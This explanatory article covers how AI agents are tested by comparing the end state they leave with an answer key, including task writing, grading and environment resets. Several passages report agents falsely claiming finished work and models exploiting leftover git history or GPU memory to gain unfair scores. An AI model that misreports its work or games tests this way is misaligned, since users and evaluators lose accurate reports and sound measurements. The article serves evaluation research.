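# Testing AI agents by comparing the end state they leave with a known correct one

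## What does it mean to judge an agent by the end state?

Final-state evaluation is a method for testing AI agents. An *agent* here is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. The tester gives the agent a job in a controlled setting, waits until it stops, and then inspects the records, files or settings it leaves behind. The agent passes if these match a result the tester already knows to be correct. What the agent wrote along the way and the order in which it acted count for little or nothing.

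Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* (August 2026) gives a simple example. A hotel guest asks a travel support agent to add a request to a booking for a quiet room away from elevators and ice machines. The agent collects the booking reference, checks the reservation and replies that it has added the request. Although the conversation reads like a success, the booking's field for special requests is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

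This case illustrates most of the subject's terms. The *environment* is everything the agent can read and change during the test, which here means a booking system, a customer database and a support desk, all with invented records. A *task* is one test case. It includes the guest's request, the starting state of the records, the tools the agent may use, and an *answer key* that describes a correct result and that the agent never sees. One attempt at the task is a *trial*. Each trial produces a *transcript*, the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results, and leaves an *end state*, the condition of the environment when the agent stops. A *grader*, usually a short program but sometimes another language model, compares the end state with the answer key and returns a result. The guest in such a test is also a language model, a *simulated user* that answers the agent's questions from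 a hidden brief. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses nearly the same terms but calls the end state the "outcome". In its example, the agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

At the start of the quiet-room task, the booking's list of special requests is empty and a support ticket is open. To pass, the agent must leave the preference on the booking and the ticket marked as solved, with "modification-completed" as the resolution. Microsoft adds that testers must control the starting state and every way the records can change, because otherwise nobody can attribute the end state to the agent.

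### The definition in symbols

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, a set of 40 personal-assistant tasks involving calendars, email, notes and files, write the idea down formally. A task starts with a request q and an environment in a starting state s₀. The agent acts, the environment changes, and after H steps the agent stops and leaves the state s_H. Among all the states the environment could be in, some would satisfy the target G. Call the set of these acceptable states S_G. The agent succeeds when

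s_H ∈ S_G

that is, when the actual end state is a member of the acceptable set. A program V, the verifier, carries out the test. The agent sees only q and the starting environment, while G, V and the scoring rubric stay on the tester's side.

A "state" here covers all the tools together, including the inbox, the calendar and the file system, so the condition also applies to things the agent should have left alone. Suppose the agent adds the quiet-room request to the right booking but also cancels another guest's stay. The request is recorded correctly, but the end state is outside S_G because the cancellation is a *collateral change*, a change the task did not call for.

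Whoever writes the task decides how large to make S_G. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) made it as small as possible in *τ-bench*, an early set of customer-service tasks. They wrote each simulated user's brief so that company policy and the user's wishes together allow only one final database, and the agent's database must be identical to it. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) likewise kept only tasks with a single correct end state in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the research paper on ThinkingBox. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses a slightly looser criterion, a state "equivalent" to the target, which leaves open what counts as equivalent.

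The quiet-room task shows how fine that question can get. In Microsoft's blog post, the answer key requires the entry "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". Li and colleagues show a real trial of the same booking in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 entered only "quiet room" and passed. The blog post may add detail to the real answer key, or the comparison may accept the shorter entry. Either way, someone had to decide that the shorter entry was good enough.

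Most graders of this kind are all-or-nothing. Li and colleagues write the verdict as a product of checks, V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m, where each check is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not, so one failed check makes the verdict 0. *OpenApps* (2025), which tests agents on simulated applications, also counts a task as complete only if every condition on the state holds. Liang and colleagues grade less strictly than their definition implies. Their rubric awards points, and their headline pass rate counts the tasks on which an agent scored above 60.

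V is an attempt to test for membership in S_G, and S_G is an attempt to write down what doing the task properly means, so either can be wrong. A *false pass* is a trial that the grader marks as a success although the agent did not do the task properly, and a *false fail* is the reverse.

### Grading the message

The easiest alternative is to grade the agent's final message. This doesn't require an environment that a program can inspect, since a language model can read the message and judge whether the job sounds finished. But agents often report work they have not done.

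Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success when they have failed. The data were 9,876 public transcripts from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and a check of the end state had already marked 1,730 of them as failures. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% and 48% of the failures ended with the agent claiming success; one agent announced a $686 refund that was not in the database. In the telecom tasks the share was only 3%. The simulated user there can check the state independently, which may be why false claims are rarer, though Advani warns that one such domain is not enough to establish this. A second sample came from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where some agents file an explicit verdict on their own work. Where agents filed a verdict on a failed task, 75.8% of the verdicts were "success". Those agents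 ran on models of the GPT-4 generation, and the figure covers only two of the four agent designs, so it is poor evidence about the rate in current agents. It does show that agents can made false claims of success in explicit verdicts as well as in customer-service conversations.

In Advani's tests, a second model reading the transcript did not reliably catch these cases. Advani tried five models under five sets of instructions and scored them by AUROC, which is the chance that the judge finds a random false claim of success more suspect than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best judge reached 0.64, with the agent's final message deleted from the transcript. The same model scored 0.632 when it was given the full task specification instead. The judges were treating confident language, which is common in false claims of success, as evidence that the agent had completed the task.

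### Grading the route

A tester can also compare the agent's tool calls with a stored list. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) includes the usual checks: whether the calls exactly match the whole reference sequence, whether the required tools appear in the right order, and whether the agent passed the right values to each tool. This kind of grader catches an agent that never attempted the update, but it also fails agents that did the job another way.

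Microsoft gives a deliberately brittle test for the quiet-room task, which requires exactly four calls: get the booking, get the customer profile, modify the booking, update the ticket. The GPT-5.4 trial that passed made eight. The agent searched the hotel's policies twice, looked up the booking and the customer profile, made two lookups in the support system, and then changed the booking and closed the ticket. An exact comparison would fail this trial. A looser test that requires the four listed calls in order but allows others in between would pass it, but only because the agent happened to fetch the booking before the profile. The booking, profile and two support lookups do not depend on one another and change nothing, so the agent could make them in any of 24 orders and leave the same records, but even the looser test would fail the half of those orders in which the profile comes before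 the booking.

*EnvFactory* (2026) adds that the arguments in tool calls, like the order of the calls, can vary harmlessly. For example, two agents may ask a search tool for different numbers of results and both find what they need. Such variation can have a large effect on scores. In *EO-Gym* (2026), where agents answer questions about Earth-observation data, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.697 on a measure of whether it used the reference tools at all and 0.365 on matching the reference sequence exactly. It often gathered the right evidence through exploratory or redundant steps.

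One way to fix this is to list several valid routes. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for scoring agents, supports this and scores each trial against the route that fits it best. The list only covers routes someone thought of, and Anthropic reports that agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not anticipate. Even a perfect match shows only that the agent followed a listed route. According to *AuditKIT*'s documentation, a trace of calls does not show that the agent used the results.

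An agent's tool calls can fail even when it reports success. In one failed trial that Li and colleagues describe, an employee of a fictional bank asks for write access to an admin panel. The agent calls the tool that grants access and gets an error, because the employee already has read-only access, which the agent should have revoked first. It then tells the employee that the access has been updated. A grader that reads this message would probably pass the agent, and so would one that looks only for the granting call. Checking the end state reveals the failure, because the table of access rights has 12 rows instead of the 13 in the answer key, and the support ticket that policy requires is missing.

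Li and colleagues also counted how often these surface signs mislead. They took 79,853 trials, by 12 models, that had failed the end-state check, and asked how many would look complete to a weaker grader:

| What the weaker grader looks for | Share of failed trials that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| A final message that declares the job done and asks no question | 84.86% |
| The same, plus at least one call to a tool that changes records | 80.88% |
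| The same, plus no explicit error in the last tool response | 67.24% |

These shares are calculated as if every end-state verdict were correct, so they include any trials that failed because of a faulty answer key. It would take tens of thousands of such trials to change the overall pattern.

The route and the message are still worth checking. Some requirements are about the route itself, such as a rule that forbids a particular action, and for these Microsoft also checks the calls. *EnvFactory*, which trains agents, combines a score for the route with a score for the final database, on the ground that neither comparison settles correctness alone. It also subtracts a penalty for long call sequences. Checking only the end state can miss errors too. In *EnvOpt* (2026), a truthful report and a false claim of delivery earn the same full reward. Still, when the point of the work is to change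 a record, the record is the natural thing to check first, and the route and the message are better used to supplement that check than to replace it.

### How testers came to check end states

Early tests of language models stored one correct answer per question. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) follows this approach through the question sets GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, and argues that comparing an output with a reference label is not enough when a system takes many steps and changes things along the way. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content manager. They checked whether the agent had achieved the goal, because earlier tests that compared action sequences ignored other valid solutions. In 2024 Yao and colleagues added the simulated customer and the comparison of whole databases.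 Tests of function calling changed in a similar way. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* compares the structure of individual calls but also includes settings with several steps and a persistent state.

### Which work suits the method

Judging an agent by the end state requires that its work leave a result a program can read, and that someone can specify in advance which results are acceptable. Bookings, refunds, insurance claims and access rights easily meet both conditions, as do file edits and computer settings. Anthropic cites OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks whose graders inspect files, application settings and database contents after the agent stops.

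Code also suits the method, even though a program usually has too many correct versions to list. Tests define the acceptable end states by how the program behaves. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, a repair passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no others break. S_G is then enormous, but a computer can still decide whether a given end state belongs to it by running the tests.

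Comparing end states works badly for questions, because answering one changes nothing. When Zhou and colleagues ask an agent when the user last bought shampoo, they have to grade the reply against a stored answer. Many tasks combine a question with a change. In a τ-bench task, a customer returns a water bottle and wants to know how much money two options would save. The agent passes only if the database shows the correct return and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. In the quiet-room task, the agent should also tell the guest that the hotel cannot guarantee the room, and Microsoft uses a judge model for that one check.

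A research report is hard to judge by its end state, even though it leaves a file. A program can confirm that the file exists and perhaps that a revenue figure in it is right, but Anthropic points out that experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive and that the facts it rests on keep changing. Advice is hard to judge for the same reasons, and it usually leaves no record. Even in customer service, some complaints have several defensible resolutions. Li and colleagues excluded such cases, so a ThinkingBox score covers only requests with one correct end state.

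## How are a task and its correct end state written?

To turn the quiet-room request into a task, an author has to write a booking for the agent to change, a request that makes clear what the guest wants, and an answer key that describes how the booking should look afterwards. All three must agree. Most authors also store a *reference solution*, a sequence of actions or a finished result that satisfies the key. When people write these pieces separately, the pieces can end up describing slightly different tasks, a problem *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) calls "artifact drift". Drift can cause a false pass or a false fail. Much of the work of writing a task goes into preventing drift or catching it before anyone reports a score.

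### The three stages of τ-bench

Several later task sets follow the procedure that Yao and colleagues used for τ-bench in 2024. Yao and colleagues began by designing the database layout, tools and company policy by hand for an online shop and an airline, keeping all three as simple as they could. Simple rules are easier to keep consistent and make it easier to work out the right answer to a task. In the shop, for example, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, and can exchange an item only for another version of the same product. The tools enforce some of the rules, for example by returning an error if the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in the policy document. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags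 the agent enters, so an agent that misreads the policy leaves a wrong record.

In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote code to fill the databases. The researchers supplied an example record and fixed small bugs in the code. They then used it to generate 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders for the shop, and 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations for the airline. The same code could easily generate more records, such as 10,000 customers.

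The third stage, writing the tasks, was slow and mostly manual. An author wrote a brief for the simulated customer, ran a trial with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcript, and rewrote anything that could let the conversation end in more than one way. The author repeated this until certain that only one final database was possible. The author could write the answer key by copying and correcting the agent's tool calls, which was easier than starting from nothing. Yao and colleagues also ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times with the same agent, for a total of more than 4,600 trials, and inspected the tasks on which it rarely or never succeeded.

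Yao and colleagues found further problems by reading failed trials. GPT-4o failed 40 of the 115 trials in a single pass over the retail tasks, and they traced four of these failures to typos or ambiguity in the customer's brief, which they then fixed. They also acknowledge that tuning the briefs by watching one particular agent may have biased them.

The reward for all this effort is cheap grading, because nobody has to judge the conversation.

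### What one missing detail does

In the water-bottle task, the correct outcome depends on the customer's preferences, the policy and the savings. The customer, Mei Davis, wants to return the bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money. The policy allows only one return or exchange on the order, and the return saves more, so it is the only correct change. The answer key contains one call to the return tool, with the order number, the item number and a credit card to receive the refund.

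But the brief that Yao and colleagues print does not mention the credit card. The shop's policy lets a refund go either to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. If Mei paid by credit card and also holds a gift card, she can ask for either, so two end states of the database are correct, but only one matches the key. The simulated customer has no instruction about which to choose. It might pick the credit card in one trial and the gift card in the next, and an agent that handled both conversations perfectly would fail the second.

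The brief therefore works only if Mei's profile gives her just one way to receive the money. An author can't assume this, because the code that generated the profiles gives each customer between one and four payment methods. Yao and colleagues use an unspecified payment method as their example of how a brief can lead to different databases. An author who notices the problem can easily fix it by naming the card in the brief or limiting the customer to one option.

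### Choosing the need, the records and the wording

Yao and colleagues invented their customers' problems, but a team testing its own agent can often do better by using real ones. Anthropic suggests starting with the checks that developers already make by hand before each release, then going through the bug tracker and support queue, prioritizing the failures that hurt users most. Real cases may contain private information, though. To avoid releasing customer transcripts, Li and colleagues wrote new tasks for ThinkingBox with synthetic records, based on recurring kinds of business request such as refunds, booking changes and claim updates.

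Task writers may be tempted to choose whatever is easy to check. *OpenComputer* (2026), a system that generates tasks for agents operating desktop software, addresses this by having a model propose realistic user goals before it sees what the grader can inspect. If a program could inspect the result of a proposed task but the grader has no function for it yet, the system adds one. Someone writing tasks by hand can do the same by writing down what the user needs first, then working out how to grade it.

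The starting records affect a task's difficulty as much as the request does. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Tool Decathlon* that finding the right files among ten is harder than working in a folder that holds one, even if the requests are nearly identical. About two thirds of their 108 tasks, which span 32 applications, start from records they prepared, such as a university course with dozens of students. For *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 106 new tasks by working backward from the finished product. They listed the intermediate results it needed and supplied the materials for each, so every record the agent has to find serves a purpose.

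Deciding how much the request should spell out is harder. Anthropic's rule is that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. In an example from its audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a request for a script might not specify where to save it even though the tests check only one particular place, so an agent could write a perfect script and still fail. But Li, Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave their requests vague because real users are vague. In one task, the agent has to update candidate information in a recruitment database from a set of résumés without being told the format, so it must look at the existing entries and copy their style.

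These two approaches are compatible as long as the agent can find the missing detail and that detail has only one reasonable reading. The recruitment database contains examples of the right format, but nothing in the script task pointed to the right folder. A simulated user can also supply missing details. In ThinkingBox, each user has an opening request and separate facts to disclose only when the agent asks, so the request can be incomplete without making the task ambiguous.

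Anthropic suggests that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt at the task passes, and should be able to pass the task themselves. The Mei Davis brief might well fail this test if she had a gift card, since one expert could accept a refund to it and another could insist on the credit card. The test is less helpful when the experts overlook the same thing as the task's author. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy in a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, and the grader failed its solution even though, according to Anthropic, it was better for the customer than the expected one.

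### Three ways to obtain the answer key

τ-bench stores the correct changes as tool calls. To get the expected database, a program takes a fresh copy of the starting records and runs the calls on it. For Mei Davis this means running one return. The author does not have to write out what a thousand orders should look like afterwards, and consequences such as the order's new status, "return requested", appear automatically. If someone later corrects a price in the starting records, replaying the calls brings the key up to date. The disadvantage is that replay produces exactly one end state, so it suits only tasks where one is right. It also cannot reveal a faulty tool, because the same fault would affect both the agent's database and the expected one.

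A second option is to save a snapshot of the correct result. This is convenient when the result is a finished file, such as a spreadsheet, that an expert can prepare without using the agent's tools. But a snapshot does not update when the starting records change, and it does not work when the correct answer changes over time. Some tasks in *The Tool Decathlon* require the agent to look up NVIDIA's current shareholders or live train times. For these, the grading script follows saved steps to fetch the correct answer when it grades the trial.

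The third option is to write conditions that a correct end state must meet. AppWorld does this for 750 tasks built from 250 scenarios. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models, uses AppWorld and describes its graders as sets of manually written assertions about the final database. Li and colleagues also write conditions for ThinkingBox, based on the request and the company policy.

Some tasks have many correct end states, and conditions can accept all of them. Rana and Ivanov give the example of two customers who each order 10 units of a product. The warehouse has 5, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and delivery time. The agent can buy from either supplier and give the warehouse stock to either customer. A check against a replayed solution would accept only one of these arrangements. Rana and Ivanov's grader accepts any arrangement that meets the deadlines and other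 rules at the lowest possible cost.

A grader built from conditions is more flexible, but it checks only what its author thought of. If the agent cancels an unrelated order, comparing the result with a full copy of the expected database reveals the change even if no one anticipated it, while a grader built from conditions misses it unless someone wrote a check for it. Liu and colleagues therefore include "preservation constraints", rules about what the agent must leave alone, in the answer key. A task can have many checks, with an average of 56 for Rana and Ivanov's easy tasks and 123 for their hard ones.

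Some authors write the conditions after watching a solution run. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a set of 1,530 command-line tasks, adjusts each test to the state that the reference solution leaves, because tests that a model writes without running anything often do not match the real system. *CrossEnv* (2026), which generates tasks that span several applications, combines the stated objective with the changes it observes during a reference run. Tests written this way can require accidental features of one solution, such as a file name the request never specified. *HERA* (2026), a system that generates tasks for training and testing agents, avoids this by fixing the conditions before any agent attempts the task. It then runs a solution to check that the conditions match what the tools really do.

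### Reference solutions and pilot trials

A reference solution is useful even when it isn't part of the answer key, because it proves that the task can be passed. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a set of tasks on real tool servers, stores a solution for every task, with an average of 9.8 tool calls. It uses these solutions to check that tasks are solvable but never to score an agent. In *HERA*, a separate agent produces the solution and sees only the request, the tool descriptions and whatever the tools return. This is a slightly stronger check, because a task's author might unknowingly write a solution using information that the agent being tested won't have.

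An author who has a reference solution can easily check that the grader fails the untouched starting state and passes the state the solution produces. *FACET* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, runs both checks in clean containers (isolated copies of the system). If either gives the wrong result, FACET attributes the fault to the request, the environment, the solution or the grader, repairs it and starts again, for at most five rounds. All 300 of Rana and Ivanov's tasks passed both checks. *HERA* adds a third check, that the grader rejects wrong or incomplete results.

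The first check doesn't suit every task, because sometimes the right response is to change nothing. If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, for instance, the correct end state is an untouched database. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), another task generator, applies the check only to tasks that call for a change, and rewrites any whose target is already true at the start. *TerminalWorld* requires every test to fail on the untouched system. Taken literally, this rules out a test that some other file is still intact, since such a test passes from the start.

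None of these checks compares the grader with the request. Suppose Mei Davis does have a gift card, and the author assumed she would use her credit card. The task still looks sound, because replaying the return to the credit card passes and doing nothing fails. To find the problem, someone who does not know the answer has to attempt the task from the request alone.

Pilot trials help find faults in tasks. *CrossEnv* has an agent attempt each task five times independently before keeping it. For the revised airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reviewers run each task and step in when a momentary error by the agent or the simulated customer might have ended the conversation early. The reviewers then checked for missing or excessive instructions and for more than one valid solution. Li and colleagues used trial runs of ThinkingBox to remove tasks with broken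 tools, inconsistent records or ambiguous goals, along with conversations that repeatedly failed to end.

A task that no agent ever passes is especially suspect. According to Anthropic, when a frontier model scores 0% over many trials, the usual cause is a broken task rather than an incapable agent. More trials make the evidence stronger, because an agent that really succeeds 5% of the time has about a 13% chance of failing 40 trials in a row but only a 0.6% chance of failing 100. A complete failure by GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 was also weaker evidence of a broken task than the same result from a current model would be, because current models are more capable.

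But looking for tasks with a 0% success rate will not find every ambiguity. If the simulated Mei Davis chose the gift card half the time, a flawless agent would score 50%, and the task would look moderately difficult. Someone has to read the transcripts of the failed runs to see that the agent did what the customer asked. Looking for zeros also will not find a grader that is too lenient, because leniency raises the success rate.

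### Generating tasks from known faults

Rewriting each brief by hand limits how many tasks a team can produce. For the telecom part of τ²-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues instead wrote small faults with known repairs and used a program to combine them into tasks. In these technical support tasks, the agent can change the customer's account, but only the simulated customer can operate the phone, which has its own tools and records.

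Each fault consists of three sets of function calls. The first creates the problem, the second repairs it, and the third checks that the phone works. For example, the calls for one fault turn airplane mode on, turn it off, and check that the service status is "connected". The faults are sorted into 15 groups, with faults that exclude or replace one another in the same group. To make a task, the program takes at most one fault from each group and joins their calls. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of groups, and ten groups with one fault each would already give 1,023.

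In one of the resulting tasks, a customer called John Smith has a phone with airplane mode on and a loose SIM card. He reports that it has shown "No Service" for the past few hours. In the example transcript, the agent first has him turn airplane mode off, which does not restore the signal. It then asks him to take out the SIM card and put it back, and the phone connects. The grader checks only for the connection, so the repairs can be made in either order.

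The program can verify each task without human help. It creates the faults, applies the repairs and confirms that all the final checks hold. It also confirms that the problem persists until the last repair, which rules out tasks where one of the faults makes no difference. This process produced 2,285 tasks. A selection of 114 has a balanced mix of problems and two to nine faults per task. The number of faults gives some control over difficulty. With GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from spring 2025, success rates fell as tasks needed more actions and were close to zero for tasks that needed more than seven.

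Barres, Dong and colleagues describe the correctness of these tasks as "provable", but the program proves only that the stored repair works and that nothing short of it does. They checked separately, by reading conversations, whether the simulated customer describes the problem clearly and behaves sensibly. The customer made mistakes in fewer conversations in telecom (8 of 50) than in retail (20 of 50), perhaps because the phone's tools limit what the customer can do. Three of the telecom mistakes and six of the retail ones were serious enough to make the task impossible. (According to the caption of the paper's table, there were no such mistakes in telecom, but the table lists three.) With such small samples, the difference between three and six could easily be chance.

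*MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training agents, runs its tests on a release of τ²-bench that has more than 75 fixes to the handwritten airline and retail tasks but leaves the generated telecom tasks unchanged. This is some evidence that generated keys contain fewer errors, though people may also have examined the older tasks more closely.

People still did a lot of the work. Language models drafted the telecom databases, tools and unit tests, which the researchers corrected by hand. A model also drafted the support policy from the finished tasks and their solutions, whereas in τ-bench the policy came first. Sierra, the company behind both task sets, announced that the generator removes the need for "laborious manual scenario writing", but the paper concludes more cautiously that extending the method to new domains still relies heavily on human experts. A generator saves labor on every task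 after the first, but somebody has to find the faults, write the repairs and decide which faults can occur together.

### Tasks written by an agent

Liang and colleagues automate more of the process in STAGE-Claw. A person supplies a short hint, such as "AI Conference Tracker", and an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the request, instructions for building the environment, the correct result and the grading program. Under its instructions, each task must require at least three distinct operations and at least two tools or sources of information, and must not depend on the real date. The agent must also answer how an agent being tested could cheat and how the task prevents it.

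A second agent then reviews the task. It builds the environment twice from a clean state and confirms that the results match. It also checks that all the parts exist, that a program can score the outcome objectively, and that the task contains real difficulties, such as sources that contradict each other. The reviewer gives a score out of 100, and any task below 80 goes back to the first agent with a list of problems. Tasks needed an average of 2.67 rounds of repair. The remaining two stages run the agent under test and grade the state it leaves.

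Three human annotators then checked the 46 tasks that the reviewing agent had approved. They could reject tasks but did not rewrite any, and they kept 40 (87%). Because the reviewing agent never tries to solve a task, its approval is weaker evidence than a successful reference run. Each accepted task cost $35 to $40 and took one to two hours to build, which Liang and colleagues give as a reason for stopping at 40. They call the result a pilot.

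### Scale against realism

The work needed to create a task varies greatly with the method. Rana and Ivanov cite TheAgentCompany, a simulated company whose 175 tasks took roughly 3,000 hours to create, or 17 hours each. *SCALECUA* (2026), a system that generates desktop tasks to train agents, requires much less work per task.

| Who made the tasks, and how | Number of tasks | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
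| Li, Zhao and colleagues, by hand | 108 | 4 to 6 hours per task, plus about 5 hours per round of checking |
| Liu and colleagues, by hand with some AI help | 191 | About $12,000 in total, including evaluation |
| Liang and colleagues, with agents and a human audit | 40 | $35 to $40 and 1 to 2 hours per task |
| Rana and Ivanov, from 29 workflow patterns | 300 | 40 hours of practitioners' time in total |
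| *SCALECUA*, with models and automatic checks | About 35,000 candidates a day | $0.93 to $1.01 per accepted task |

These figures measure different things. Rana and Ivanov's 40 hours cover interviews with ten people who work with business software and their review of early tasks, but not the engineering of the generator. The reported success rate for *SCALECUA*, 94.5%, is the share of generated graders that run, and a grader that runs can still check the wrong thing.

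Rana and Ivanov's method is the most thorough attempt to produce many tasks without drift. They write each kind of purchasing or manufacturing job as a mathematical problem with variables, rules and a cost to minimize. A solver finds the best solution for a given set of orders, prices and deadlines, and a program then produces the request, the starting records, the reference solution and the grader from the same solved problem. Generating all 300 tasks took about 11 minutes, during which the program discarded 732 other combinations, 275 because they failed a quick check and 457 because the solver ran out of time.

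A single source keeps the request, solution and grader consistent, but it also spreads any mistake to all of them. If the specification misstates a rule about supplier contracts, every replay will still pass. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge this risk, which makes the practitioners' review important even though it took only 20 hours. The method also requires tasks that can be described mathematically. Buying stock at the lowest cost fits this requirement, as do many scheduling problems, but a customer who changes her mind halfway through a complaint is harder to describe this way.

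Generated tasks are also less varied than you might expect from their number. The 2,285 telecom tasks recombine the same small set of faults and involve only 5 plans, 9 phone lines and 4 customers. They are a good test of whether an agent can keep going through a long repair, but they reveal little about how it handles a problem their designers never considered. Real support queues contain such problems, but it takes hours to turn each one into a task with a single defensible answer. For a team with its own agent, it makes sense to convert the most important requests by hand and use a generator to vary their customers, amounts and combinations of faults.

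## How does every trial start from the same state?

Suppose one trial of the quiet-room task adds the preference to the booking and closes the ticket, and nobody restores the records before the next trial. An agent that does nothing in the second trial will pass. An agent that does the job properly may fail because the booking lists the request twice. The grader compares the records correctly both times, but the second result does not measure how well the second agent did the task.

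The end state depends on more than what the agent does:

s_H = F(s₀, a, u, w)

Here s₀ is the starting state, a is the agent's actions, u is the user's messages and actions, and w is everything else that can affect the environment during the trial, such as another trial, the date or a shortage of memory. A tester can attribute the end state to the agent only if every trial has the same s₀, w doesn't vary, and u is as consistent as the language model simulating the user allows.

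### One trial in ThinkingBox

Microsoft tested 12 models on 507 ThinkingBox tasks with 20 trials per task, or 121,680 trials in total. Nobody could reset that many environments by hand, so a program called the Session Proxy does it. The proxy sits between the agent and the servers that hold the records and tools. For the quiet-room task, one server provides all the booking, support, customer and payment tools. A trial has six steps:

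1. ThinkingBox loads the task. It combines the travel company's basic records with those for this task and selects the tools the agent may use.
2. The proxy creates an isolated session. It starts a new server process and loads the starting records into it.
3. The agent and the simulated user hold their conversation. The agent's tool calls go through the proxy to the server, while the user answers questions from a private brief with the booking reference and the room preference.
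4. ThinkingBox collects the changed records from the server, along with the transcript, the tool calls and the final reply.
5. The grader runs its assertions on the records. In this task, a judge model also checks the agent's reply.
6. The proxy destroys the session by shutting down the server process, even if the trial has crashed.

The next trial gets a new process with the same starting records. This also works for trials that run at the same time, since each has its own session number and its own copy of the records.

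### Separate views for the agent and the grader

The proxy uses three reserved tools to load the records, collect the changes and shut down the server. The agent never sees these tools. If it could call the first one, it could replace the records instead of doing the task. The grader has to detect changes to any booking, even if the agent looks up only one. The session number lets the agent and the grader use different tools on the same records.

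A grader can also overwrite the records it is supposed to inspect. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes how this happened with τ-bench. The grader first computes a hash, a short code that represents the contents of the agent's database. It then resets the database, replays the reference solution in it and computes a second hash to compare with the first, but it never restores the agent's records. The first verdict is unaffected, because the grader has already taken the agent's hash. But Chen's software graded each trial again after the conversation had ended, when the database contained the result of the reference solution. The grader then compared that result with itself, so even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

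Chen corrected the results by replaying the agents' recorded tool calls on clean databases. Over 4,320 trials, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The four agents lost between 24 and 34 points each. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had led by a negligible 0.3 points, dropped to third, almost 9 points behind the new leader. These errors came from the second grading and do not affect the scores that τ-bench itself computes.

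The replay can also contaminate transcripts. Chen cites a user who audited a public archive and found that 1,523 of 2,334 airline records ended with the reference solution's tool calls, added after the agent's own.

The simplest precaution is to save the agent's end state before grading starts and let the grader work on a copy. τ²-bench instead replays the agent's calls and the reference solution in two new environments. This requires tools that behave the same way twice. Chen cites reports of failures when a tool's output depends on the time.

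### What to freeze and what to reset

The date is part of the starting state. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days and the environment uses the real date, a return that was correct when someone wrote the task will break the policy a month later. A fixed clock prevents this, as does Liang and colleagues' rule that no task may depend on the real date.

Resetting the visible records and files may not be enough. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (a record of past versions of files) left by earlier trials. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem in KernelBench, where agents write code for graphics processors. The correct results stayed in the processor's memory, and an agent's code could obtain them by reading outside its own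 area. The git history supplied with a task also needs checking. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score on the SWE-bench Pro coding tasks fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the company sealed the git history and restricted internet access.

Leftovers can also lower scores. If old files fill a shared disk, many trials may fail together. Anthropic points out that such trials are not independent, so 20 failures caused by one full disk provide no more evidence about the agent than a single failure would.

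Testers need to freeze package versions and web pages because these change even when nobody runs a trial. Zhu and colleagues recommend fixing the whole environment when a task set is released and telling the agent which versions of its tools to use. If a task needs an outside service, they advise testers to watch for interruptions and stop the evaluation if one occurs, because an outage can otherwise look like a series of failures by the agent. Storing a complete copy of the software is not enough if the agent still fetches things from the internet. Terminal-Bench 2.0 stored such copies, but Terminal-Bench 2.1 (2026) had to repair nine of the 89 tasks after outside dependencies changed.

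*The Tool Decathlon* fetches the correct answer at grading time for tasks that depend on live information. This keeps the answer key up to date, but trials on different days are still slightly different tests.

### Computing resources

Memory, processor speed and time limits also affect what an agent can do. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured the size of this effect. Anthropic began investigating when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

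Each trial ran in a container with one setting for guaranteed memory and another for the limit at which the system kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount recommended for the task, so a brief spike in memory use could end a trial that would otherwise have succeeded. The service behind the official leaderboard did not end trials over such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the same tasks under six resource limits, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap, with the same Claude model and agent software each time.

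| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

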